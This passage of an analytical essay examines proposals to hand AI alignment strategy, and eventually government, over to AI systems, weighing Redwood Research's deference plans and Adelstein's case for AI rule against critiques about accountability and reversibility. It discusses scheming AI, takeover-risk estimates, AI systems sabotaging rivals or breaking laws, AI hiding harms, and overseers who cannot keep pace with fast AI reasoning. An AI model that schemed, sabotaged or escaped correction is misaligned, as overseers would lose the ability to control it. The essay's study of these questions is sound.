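The idea extends an older one, that a sufficiently corrigible AI would help people make it even more corrigible. The systems in the basin also need good judgment about questions on which they get little feedback, because a perfectly obedient system could still build a far more capable successor before anyone knew how to align it.

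Staying in the basin takes effort that a reckless rival can spend on capabilities. Redwood Research calls this extra effort a tax. Suppose a leading developer and its rival can each reach a new level of capability every ten days, but only the leader makes the extra effort. If the tax is 50 percent, the leader loses five days at each level, and a 30-day lead lasts for six levels. If safety takes ten times as much effort as capabilities, the leader loses 100 days at the first level. The AI systems might gain time by making deals with rivals, sabotaging them or giving them better alignment methods. Greenblatt expects the tax to become small eventually, but thinks the total could be substantial.

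He is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works and how easily developers could reach it. If there is no basin, AI systems could take over other tasks but not making later handovers go well, and developers would need a different long-term plan. He finds it more plausible that the basin exists but is very hard to reach.

Greenblatt tentatively estimates that, given a good start, the AI systems would have a greater than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month. The estimate leaves out the chance of getting a good start, for which the paper gives no figure. If that chance were 50 percent, and a bad start always ended in failure, the overall chance of success would be about 45 percent. The paper also warns that deferring in a rush carries huge risks. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment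 risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the risk of an AI takeover ranged from 7 percent, for the plan with the most political support, to 75 percent, for a world with almost no dedicated effort.

Experts also disagree about what good judgment on AI safety looks like. Greenblatt replies that AI systems would probably do well enough with judgment like that of any of several thoughtful people who disagree widely, including Kokotajlo, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Greenblatt thinks poor choices within this range might make the work five times slower, but would not greatly increase the risk if the systems had a moderate amount of time. This reply is reasonable for deciding which experiments to run first, but less convincing for deciding whether to build the next model at all. Kaplan helps lead a company that builds such models, while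 Soares wants the world to stop before superintelligence, so an AI system with Kaplan's judgment might build a model that one with Soares's judgment would refuse to build.

### The case for handing over early

Redwood Research recommends handing over to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, and probably no cleverer than top human experts. More capable systems are more likely to be scheming, are harder to oversee, and would do more damage if stolen. Systems at the level of human experts would already think much faster than people, perhaps more than 30 times as fast.

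One commentator has reconstructed the argument with numbers. A rival is three months away from AI that can improve itself very rapidly on existing hardware. To prepare for this, the leading company needs advances in machine learning and philosophy that would take people decades. If the job is 100 to 500 times too large for the time available, it amounts to

0.25 years × 100 = 25 years, up to 0.25 years × 500 = 125 years.

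The size of the job is a guess. The commentator thinks AI systems could speed up such work perhaps tenfold if people had to check all of it, which would produce two and a half years of progress in three months. On these figures, the company can finish in time only if it stops checking the work.

AI systems working without human checks would also have to be fast enough. The commentator lists three main sources of speed.

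| Source of speed | Claimed gain | What the gain assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking | 50 times | The top of the range of speeds that Redwood Research mentions for such systems is about this high |
| 100,000 workers instead of 1,000 | 10 to 20 times | Most of the hundredfold increase in labor goes to waste |
| Working around the clock | 3 times | People would otherwise work 56 hours a week |

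Together these give a speedup of 1,500 to 3,000 times, well above what the job requires. Even if the systems think only 30 times as fast as people and longer hours add nothing, the total is 300 to 600 times, which covers most of the range.

These figures apply only to work that is purely thinking. By Amdahl's law, even if AI does everything else 1,500 times as fast, a hundredfold speedup is possible only if less than about 0.9 percent of the original work must still be done at the old speed. For a 500-fold speedup, the limit is about 0.13 percent. In a 25-year job, 0.9 percent is about 12 weeks, which is nearly all of the three months. All the waiting for computer chips, training runs and human decisions has to fit into that time. A four-month experiment that can't be shortened would miss the deadline however fast the AI is.

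Whether weaker systems are good enough also depends on how much work remains. Greenblatt argues that it makes little difference whether AI systems work 20 or 500 times as fast as people, because people will already have spent months making the handover safe. That is right if a year of work remains, which would take 18 days at the lower speed and less than a day at the higher one. But 25 years of work would take 15 months at 20 times human speed, far too long if a rival is three months away. The weaker systems would then need to make up the difference by working in greater numbers or by quickly handing over to faster successors, and Redwood Research allows for both.

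A company can also hand over too late. If it uses most of its lead for testing, its AI systems may have too little time to finish the alignment work. The company might then train a larger model to work faster, which uses up more of the lead and produces a system that needs more testing. Greenblatt worries that companies will be biased toward this mistake, because handing over sounds more frightening than training a more powerful model.

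Greenblatt's rule for timing is to compare what people and AI systems could each do with the next week or month. People should keep the work as long as their efforts reduce the risk of a bad handover by more than the AI systems would gain from the extra time. Nobody knows how to measure either quantity well, and he expects that developers will have to guess.

### The AI 2040 alignment roadmap

The AI Futures Project names Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen among the authors of *AI 2040*. The two also wrote an alignment roadmap to accompany the scenario, which they call a very rough draft. In the scenario itself, a treaty gives researchers a decade or more. The roadmap is mainly for a world without one, and it makes two assumptions:

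- A responsible company is in the lead, and its leaders will accept very costly measures, such as slowing down for several months.
- Rivals would overtake it within 1 to 12 months.

In the first phase, the company prepares until AI triples the labor going into its research. In the second, it uses AI to speed up safety work while continuing to train more capable models. It then pauses, uses most of its lead to make a handover safe, and hands over before the lead runs out.

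The pause should normally begin when models reach the minimum capability for a handover. At this level, a model could do the job if people aligned it properly and improved a few narrow skills. It must at least be able to automate AI research and ongoing technical safety work. A model can reach this threshold before anyone should trust it.

Greenblatt and Larsen would not pause earlier, because weaker models help less with safety research. They would not normally pause later either, because the danger would keep growing and people would struggle to understand more capable models' work quickly enough to benefit from it. But a company may not recognize the right moment. Larsen's 80 percent range for how much AI would speed up AI research at this level is 5 to 100 times, and he calls even that range very uncertain.

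The time a company has to prepare for the handover depends heavily on the length of its lead. If the AI systems need one month after the handover, as in Greenblatt's estimate, a company with a 12-month lead has 11 months to prepare. With a two-month lead it has one month, and with a one-month lead it has none. Greenblatt expects testing judgment and alignment in only a few months to be a mess, and thinks it would be much easier with a few years. With a lead near the lower end of the roadmap's range, the company would have to choose between handing over to a barely tested system and following another plan.

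The roadmap describes some other plans. The company could stop improving its models, give its safety research to its rivals and let them overtake it, though its chief executive would probably refuse. It could also try to create digital copies of human minds that run as fast as AI. Greenblatt very tentatively estimates that this would take three to five years of massive effort even with powerful AI, so it would not fit into a 12-month lead.

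Greenblatt and Larsen write that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the roadmap, and they expect real companies to behave much less reasonably.

### What an early mistake would cost

In the reconstruction of the case for early handover, a failure after one month counts as no worse than a failure after six. This acknowledged simplification leaves out other developments that could reduce the danger in the meantime, such as governments agreeing to slow down or the rival running into technical trouble. If such a development had a 5 percent chance of occurring each month, a company that waited five more months would have a 23 percent chance of not needing the handover at all. A company that had already handed over to a scheming system could not benefit from it.

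In an interview that Reed summarizes, a critic of current AI development says that when a capabilities experiment produces a weak model, developers notice and try again, but they may be unable to reverse a serious alignment failure. A chain of handovers depends on the systems repairing small faults, so it offers little protection if the first system won't repair them.

Supporters of early handover reply that waiting is also dangerous. If the rival had a 5 percent chance each month of building a dangerous system, that risk would cancel out the hope of rescue in this example. The argument for early handover is therefore strongest when the company has good evidence that the rival is close to building such a system and reckless. Suspicion alone is weaker grounds, because the company has a commercial reason to believe it.

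### Whether AI judgment will keep up

AI systems may learn to automate research long before they can reason well about philosophy or strategy, because companies can train and sell research skill more easily. Greenblatt expects commercial pressure to narrow the gap, since customers also want good work on tasks that are moderately hard to check. However, the roadmap warns that models are good at bluffing that can pass for philosophy.

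*AI 2040* relies heavily on philosophical competence. It forbids torture and slavery in future space settlements, and may leave AI systems to work out what those words cover, including which experiences count as negative. When a reader questioned this, a co-author agreed that such competence may be very difficult to achieve and may not arrive by default, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

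Greenblatt and Larsen favor some work on training judgment early, so that a smaller model is good enough to take over alignment strategy. But better judgment would also help schemers and people who want to seize power, and it could make a model more likely to notice that its aims differ from its developers'.

A harder problem arises if good judgment requires learning from very little evidence, as human experts do. An AI that learned this efficiently could also train on far more material than any person, and might soon become superhuman. There would then be no long period in which AI was wise enough to take over alignment strategy but still weak enough to test safely. Greenblatt guesses that such efficient learning isn't necessary, but says the possibility makes deference look substantially less attractive.

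### Handing over without deciding to

A company might hand over alignment strategy without following any of these plans. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to drift past the minimum capability while insisting that people remain in charge.

This fits the AI Futures Project's wider expectation that powerful actors will hand over trust too early and decisions too late. The result could be a period when people already bear the risk of an AI takeover but miss much of the benefit, because they still make decisions that AI systems could make better and faster. The group is not confident that such a period would be a mistake.

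Companies have political reasons to avoid an open handover. A company that admitted to deferring to its AI systems would have to show that they were safe enough, and it could avoid this and keep improving them by denying that it deferred. A wise and honest system might also tell staff that their employer was being reckless, which gives the employer a reason to train the honesty out. Redwood Research adds that leaders might ignore a system's advice to slow down. For example, a chief executive might prefer a 90 percent chance of personally building superintelligence, with a 30 percent chance of an AI takeover, to a 20 percent chance of building it with no risk of takeover.

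Even a treaty wouldn't remove this problem. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a critique of *AI 2040*, points out that the possible disasters listed in the scenario result from human failures even though the monitoring works. Regulators defer too much to companies, and decision-makers approve safety arguments because they want their own project to succeed. Measuring capability thresholds carefully would make it harder to pass them by accident, but somebody would still have to act on the measurements.

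### Buying time instead

Most supporters of deliberate handover would rather have more time. Redwood Research calls buying time highly preferable to deferring in a rush. People disagree about whether anyone can count on getting that time. An essay on Anthropic's alignment research blog argues that solving alignment definitively could easily take many years, and that developers cannot rely on waiting that long, given competition, weak regulation and the benefits of using AI sooner. By contrast, the critic Reed interviewed wants governments to intervene now and thinks that fewer than ten company executives and political leaders might be able to slow development substantially.

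How best to use extra time depends on how much there is. With only a few months, Greenblatt would spend a larger share of that time at the highest level of capability that people can keep reasonably safe, because AI can help most with the research then. With ten years, he would slow down throughout, pause for part of the time just before the handover, and leave the AI systems some time after it. With several decades, he would slow all progress or possibly pause immediately, and look for solutions that don't depend on AI.

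Even with the slowdown in *AI 2040*, change would be very fast by ordinary standards. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. A consultant to the project objects that the ending is too abrupt. Alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI systems in 2039, and they hand over in 2040. Most citizens could not understand such a change in two years, let alone consent to it. Experts might be ready to hand over well before the public was, and the roadmap's plan for a single company leaves the public even less time to be involved.

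### Whether people would still be in control

Supporters of deliberate handover intend people to keep control of the future. In Redwood Research's plan, the AI systems obey a particular group of people, tell them the truth and let them change the systems' guidelines. The systems must not manipulate this group, and must try to stop their successors from doing so. People would also decide the long-run questions of value, including what to do with the resources of space. If all of this worked, the group could end the arrangement at any time, so the handover would not be a lock-in threshold.

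They might still struggle to use that power. If the AI systems think 50 times as fast as people, a committee that takes a weekend to consider an objection gives them 100 days to think. After three months they would have had more than 12 years, and the committee would understand little of what they had done. The systems' job would include judging whether the handover was still going well and bringing people back if that seemed better, so the committee would depend on them for advice about withdrawal as well. Greenblatt also argues that, if there is no way to slow down and the AI systems are already better than people at making deference go well, it would be better to let them repair a handover than to stop it. On that view, people would have reason not to use their power even when something had gone wrong.

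The systems would face some questions of value well before the long run. They might have to decide how persuasive they may be when lobbying a government, or whether to break a law to prevent a takeover. They would also have to work out what counts as manipulation when a speaker is far cleverer than its audience. They could ask people about the most important cases, but the systems would choose which cases to ask about and how to describe them. The committee would then be much like ministers who vote only on options an AI has drafted.

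The AI systems could close off options by succeeding. The roadmap describes four ways they might prevent a rival from building a dangerous superintelligence: sharing a cheap method of alignment, staying ahead of everyone, helping governments restrict other developers, or sabotaging rivals. Sharing the method would leave many developers in place, but sabotage could leave one company or country with no serious competitors. The roadmap mentions that the leading company could take over the world. Redwood Research does not settle which people the AI systems should obey. If they answered only to the heads of the leading company, everyone else could lose the ability to change course even if the systems were perfectly corrigible.

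For this reason, people would need to settle many long-run questions before the handover. According to *The Checklist*, an essay on what an AI company must do to succeed at safety, the company will probably have made its most important decisions by the last stage. A reader of the essay asked for a clear exit plan, with an argument that the final state would be acceptable. A developer that plans to defer to AI systems should be able to provide such a plan, which should state who may give the systems orders, who can replace those people, and how the public would learn that the systems had advised against stopping.

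## Deciding whether to hand over government

Redwood Research's plan for alignment would leave long-run questions of value to people. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about ethics as Bentham's Bulldog and is a former visiting scholar at Forethought, would eventually hand those questions to AI as well. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), he argues that AI systems should come to make most high-stakes public decisions, provided that they think carefully about morality and can change their minds about it.

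### The case for handing over

Adelstein expects AI systems to surpass people in virtue, ability and speed. Developers can train them to be compassionate and honorable, whereas evolution shaped people without regard to morality. AI systems could also solve problems too hard for people, such as how to divide the resources of space without wasting them on competition. And they could make decisions fast enough to keep up with new technology. He thinks Claude is not coherent enough to be president, but if it were, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

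A more cautious plan would keep people in charge and have AI advise them. Adelstein compares this to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. He also doubts that people would take moral advice they disliked. If AI advisers called for drastic action to relieve wild animals' suffering, most voters would probably ignore them, just as people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. People accept the reforms they mind least, which leaves the errors they are least willing to correct.

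The chess comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, while two ministers who want different things from a treaty don't agree on what counts as a good outcome.

Adelstein's case also rests on a guess about the relative value of three futures. In the best, moral truths exist and AIs discover and follow them. In the second, there are no such truths, and AIs follow a compromise among the views people would reach after careful reflection. In the third, which he expects if people stay in control, nobody steers toward any particular values. He guesses that the second future is worth less than a tenth as much as the first, and the third less than a tenth as much as the second.

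Suppose that the second future is worth 10 and the third is worth 1. If a failed handover is worth nothing, then a handover that aims at the second future beats human control whenever its chance of success is above 10 percent. But if failure is as bad as success is good, the chance of success *p* has to satisfy

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 1,

which means that it must be above 55 percent. Adelstein agrees that handing power to misaligned AIs would be extremely bad, and he would not do it without strong evidence that they were safe.

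### Six conditions and several routes

He sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions.

| Condition | What the AIs must show | Evidence he suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | They are not scheming | Good behavior in important situations where they could misbehave, or study of their inner workings |
| Philosophical aptitude | They want to find moral truths and sometimes disagree with people | Surveys of professional philosophers, and philosophy benchmarks |
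| Openness to changing values | They revise their values in response to new evidence | Current models already express concern about lock-in when asked |
| Coherence | Their preferences change only for good reasons | Steadier preferences than current models have |
| Intelligence | They are capable enough for the decisions they receive | Immense superiority to people before they make most decisions |
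| Testing | They have decided well when less was at stake | Running a company, then a period of advising people on major decisions |

Philosophical aptitude may be the hardest to establish. Philosophers can judge whether an argument is clear, but they disagree about many of the conclusions, so there is no agreed set of answers to test an AI against. Forethought's notes on Fin Moorhouse's interview with Adelstein mention one possible test, which is to train AIs with different standards of evidence and see whether they reach the same moral views. They might agree because they had found the truth, or because they had learned from the same books. Moorhouse doubted that AIs could evaluate their own philosophy well enough to improve it step by step.

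The conditions may also conflict. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why an AI aligned with human values would accept a morality that contradicts them. An AI that did accept one might have a reason to take control without people's consent. Adelstein wants AIs to be broadly moral rather than loyal to current opinion, but then, when an AI disagreed with its overseers about morality, they would have to work out whether it had discovered something or been trained badly.

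He imagines several ways in which a handover could happen:

- AIs gain political rights, and eventually outnumber human voters;
- people elect an AI, such as a "President Claude";
- groups that disagree about morality each expect reflective AIs to prove them right, and agree to let the AIs decide;
- AIs gradually make more of the important decisions because they are better at them.

As a compromise, people could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of space.

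Giving AIs political rights appeals to Adelstein because he expects nearly all future conscious beings to be digital. If so, a human government that denied them a vote would exclude far more beings than a handover would. But one reader objected that companies and states can rewrite AIs' minds and could create digital voters to suit themselves. In a country with 30 million human voters, a company running 31 million obedient copies of one model could win an election even if every human voted against it.

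Adelstein replied that AIs under a corporation's influence would presumably not be virtuous, and so would fail his conditions. The reader answered that a company could build virtuous AIs, wait until they had won the vote, and then alter them. This is a serious gap, because none of the six conditions concerns who can retrain the AIs afterward. Adelstein does propose an international project to build the governing AIs, or a rule that leading models from several companies must agree on a plan while investigators check for collusion. Either would make a takeover harder, but only while the safeguards applied to later changes as well as to the original models.

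### Whether good judgment gives a right to rule

The philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy." A doctor, for example, may know exactly what a patient should eat but has no right to force the patient to eat it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies the fallacy to AI. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) similarly argues that an AI may detect more errors than people do without gaining any authority to choose which errors society should accept.

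In the treaty case, an AI system might correctly predict that the slowdown treaty could collapse and that the enforcement treaty could trap later governments. These predictions don't settle which risk the country should take. Takahashi would have AI set out the options and show what each one neglects, and leave the choice to people. This division is reasonable, although whoever sets out the options already has a good deal of influence over the choice.

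A second argument, about responsibility, comes from *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes answerability from accountability. Engineers can make an AI system answerable by logging its outputs and auditing its performance, but accountability requires a person or institution that bears responsibility and that others can punish, remove or overrule.

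Engin and colleagues conclude that governments must never delegate decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or require moral judgment that nobody can specify in advance. They call these decisions the Non-Delegable Core. A responsible person has to take part in making each one, not just review it afterward. The enforcement treaty would clearly qualify, since it is meant to be irreversible and puts armies and police under its terms.

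They answer three objections:

- People might write the rules that an AI applies. But these decisions arise where the rules give out, so having written the rules doesn't make anyone the author of the decision.
- A second AI might review the first. This adds a link to the chain of authority, but the chain still does not end with anyone who is responsible.
- Algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect. Engin and colleagues agree, but reply that this improves the output without establishing who answers for it.

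Weizenbaum also thought that computers should never make some decisions, because they lack compassion and wisdom. Better AI might one day weaken his argument, but not this one, which doesn't depend on how good the AI's decisions are. Better AI would make the rule harder to follow, though, since people find it harder to second-guess a system that performs well. Engin and colleagues regard deference in government as effectively the same as delegation. On that view, the head of government who signed the enforcement treaty because an AI recommended it broke the rule, though an auditor would struggle to prove it.

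The argument is less convincing where it treats authority as something only people can hold. If voters elected an AI president and could dismiss it, they would have authorized it themselves. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) takes the more flexible view that AI gets its legitimacy only from the people and institutions using it, who have to keep renewing it. An elected AI might meet this condition for as long as people could remove it in practice. Human officials don't guarantee accountability either. Australia needed a royal commission to establish who was responsible for Robodebt.

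Adelstein's main reply is that the quality of public decisions may matter more than who makes them. Nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should vote on which treatments to develop, and most voters know little about what they vote on. Rost considers this the best defense of AI government but points out that it still requires an independent way to tell whether the decisions are good. A much more capable AI might be the only one able to judge whether the chosen measures of success were sound.

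Some people would object to AI rule even if it produced excellent results. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being subject to anyone's unchecked power to interfere in one's life. By that standard, even a perfectly kind AI ruler would dominate citizens who could not effectively contest its decisions.

### Deferring on moral questions

Many people who would trust an expert about the weather feel uneasy about trusting one about right and wrong. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realizes that it raises moral questions. She asks a reliable friend instead of thinking the questions through, and when the friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, she believes it.

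Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But she lacks moral understanding, because she cannot explain why it is wrong or work out what follows for a slightly different case, such as eating eggs. She may do the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. A minister who took moral conclusions from an AI would have the same trouble explaining a policy to parliament, or adapting it when circumstances changed.

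David Enoch disagrees in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). If someone else's moral judgment is more reliable, a person who refuses to defer exposes others to a greater risk of being wronged. Running that risk just to keep one's own moral understanding would be self-indulgent. This reply is especially strong for governments, because citizens suffer most of the harm when a minister gets a moral question wrong.

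Enoch's argument works only if the minister has good reason to think that the adviser is more reliable. People can learn this about a friend over many years, partly because they later come to see that the friend was right. They have much less basis for judging an AI more reliable when they may never come to share its moral conclusions. Lange's rule for factual questions suggests treating an AI's moral verdict as one reason among others. The minister could ask for the argument behind the verdict, discuss it with people who disagree, and act on the verdict if the argument holds up. By then the minister might also have some of the understanding that Eleanor lacks.

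Adelstein's essay argues that people already have reason to do what they would want after ideal reflection. For example, someone about to drink from a glass has reason to stop if it contains poison, even if they don't know it does. According to a critique that one reader had an AI system write, learning about the poison doesn't change what the drinker wants, which is to stay alive. Moral reflection, however, might change what a person wants, and someone who doesn't already believe in objective moral truth could reasonably refuse to act now on what their changed self would want.

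### Does human control also lock something in?

Critics of handover say it is irreversible, so people should wait until they are sure. Adelstein answers that the same reasoning counts against leaving power with people, who have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. He sees no obvious reason why human rule that may later pass to AI is safer than AI rule that may later pass back to humans. Every past society he knows of made terrible moral mistakes, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception.

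The two possible mistakes differ in how easily people could see and correct them.

| | Handing over to AIs that govern badly | Keeping human control when AIs would govern better |
|---|---|---|
| Would people notice? | They would notice a sudden disaster, but AIs that supplied the facts could hide slower harm | Often not, because nobody sees the better decisions that AIs would have made |
| Could the victims object? | Citizens could, if anyone with power still listened | Living people could, but animals and people not yet born could not |
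| Could people reverse it? | Only if the AIs complied and people could still govern | They could hand over later, but could not undo permanent harm done in the meantime |

Adelstein makes a good point that a government may tolerate a moral wrong for fifty years without ever receiving a signal that it has made a mistake. But keeping human control is easier to reverse than handing over government. People who refuse this year can accept next year, with better evidence about the AIs, but once they accept, they may need the AIs' cooperation to reverse the decision.

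Waiting is worthwhile only if people don't do too much permanent damage first. Suppose that a handover today has a 20 percent chance of ending in permanent disaster, and that ten more years of testing would reduce this to 5 percent. If human rule carries a 1 percent risk of permanent disaster each year, the total risk from waiting is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ × 0.95 ≈ 14 percent,

so waiting is safer. At 2 percent a year, the total rises to about 22 percent, and handing over now is slightly safer. The break-even point is about 1.7 percent a year. Nobody knows the real figures, but supporters of an early handover need to show either that human rule is very dangerous or that further testing would teach people little.

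Human control does not by itself preserve any particular values. Human governments abolished slavery and gave women the vote, as rulers died, lost elections or changed their minds. Adelstein accepts that values will drift a long way over time. His worry about lock-in therefore applies best to specific decisions people might make with AI's help, such as signing the enforcement treaty or founding an AI-run institution to preserve their beliefs. A country could refuse such steps without letting AIs govern it.

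Engin and colleagues regard a decision as less than fully legitimate if it prevents later generations from contesting it, since those generations had no say in it. A permanent handover to AI fails this test, and so does a human government's decision to permanently commit the resources of space.

### Whether a handover should be reversible

Adelstein would ideally make an early handover reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. He and Moorhouse discussed whether people should keep the right to take back control or give up that right and "tie ourselves to the mast," as Odysseus did to keep himself from steering toward the Sirens.

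His argument makes this choice difficult. He values AI government largely because it would make moral decisions that people oppose. If people could end it at any time, they would be most likely to do so when it made such a decision. Giving up the power to end it would prevent this, but would also prevent them from escaping AIs that had gone wrong. A government that wanted both safety and unpopular moral reforms could require a delay or a second vote before taking power back, which would protect the reforms from sudden anger without making them permanent.

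In an emergency, the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator for at most six months, with orders to preserve the constitution. Cincinnatus reportedly won his war in 458 BC and resigned after sixteen days. Rost argues that the system worked because dictators belonged to a society that expected them to step down and could punish them if they refused. Social expectations and the threat of punishment would constrain an AI less if it were much more capable than everyone around it. Twentieth-century governments often extended emergency powers well beyond their original purpose, even though human officials held them.

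A right to take power back could also lose its value while it remained in the constitution. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes how people may still appear to have a momentous choice after AI has weakened their ability to make it. Citizens might vote every ten years on whether to continue AI government, but after thirty years few would have any experience of human government.

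### The comparison with representative democracy

Adelstein describes representative democracy as a kind of handoff. Voters do often defer, since few can check a defense budget or a banking law. They trust a party to judge these things and may never learn whether it judged well.

Rost argues that delegating to experts works because the people who delegate can monitor the experts, assess their performance and revoke their power. Legislators may not understand a central bank's economic models, but they can see whether inflation met its target, question the governor in public and appoint someone else.

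These checks are useful partly because they can fail separately. Suppose published records, public questioning and the appointments process each have a 30 percent chance of missing a serious failure. If they work independently, all three miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. If all three depend on the same officials' ability to understand the institution, they may all miss it 30 percent of the time. Rost expects the checks to fail together like this when an AI is far more capable than its overseers. He assumes a single system whose reasoning nobody can follow, and grants that several systems checking one another might do better.

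Democracy also limits how much advantage any representative can gain over the voters. Opposition parties look for the government's mistakes because they want to win, politicians usually have to live under the laws they pass, and another party is ready to replace a defeated government. Human voters choosing between AI candidates could keep some of these protections, but only if the candidates' developers were truly independent of one another and the voters had other sources of information.

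If AIs could vote as well, the comparison would be much weaker. In a country with 50 million human voters and 950 million digital ones, humans voting unanimously to remove the government would still need more than 47 percent of the digital voters to join them. One of Adelstein's readers suspected that people might not feel much difference between this and rule by a single kindly AI. Another replied that one person's vote already counts for almost nothing in any large democracy. That is true of individuals, but a large enough group of people can still win an election today.

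Adelstein also compares a handover to the way each generation gradually gives up power to the next. Children do grow up to replace their rulers, often with different values. But they are generally no more capable than their parents and will also die, whereas an AI government would not have to give way to anyone.

### What developers' documents say

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how they want their models to behave, and these differ over how far a model should follow its own view of what is good. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Models should instead follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in a set order of priority. The company says that if models pursued the goal autonomously, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for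 society on a very broad scale.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, calls for models to use good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the new version's five central values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The revision also adds a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

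Anthropic's guidance for Claude is closer to Adelstein's position, and he quotes it with approval. Anthropic hopes Claude will eventually be good by the standards of a true, universal ethics, if there is one. If there isn't, Claude should follow a consensus that would emerge as humanity's moral traditions developed, or failing that, the document's own ideals of honesty, harmlessness and care. This is a hope about Claude's character, and Anthropic does not propose in the passage that Claude should govern anyone.

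None of these rules would prevent a head of government from deferring to a model. The model could follow the Model Spec, honestly answer a question about the two treaties and accept correction from anyone entitled to give it, while the head of government did whatever it recommended. The human agency principle might help if it led the model to explain the choice instead of just making a recommendation, but a busy leader could skip the explanation.

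The documents also leave much authority with the companies. OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the limits within which developers and users, including governments, may direct its models. If a country let such a model make its most important decisions, OpenAI could revise the Model Spec, retrain the model, and so change how the country was governed without consulting its voters.
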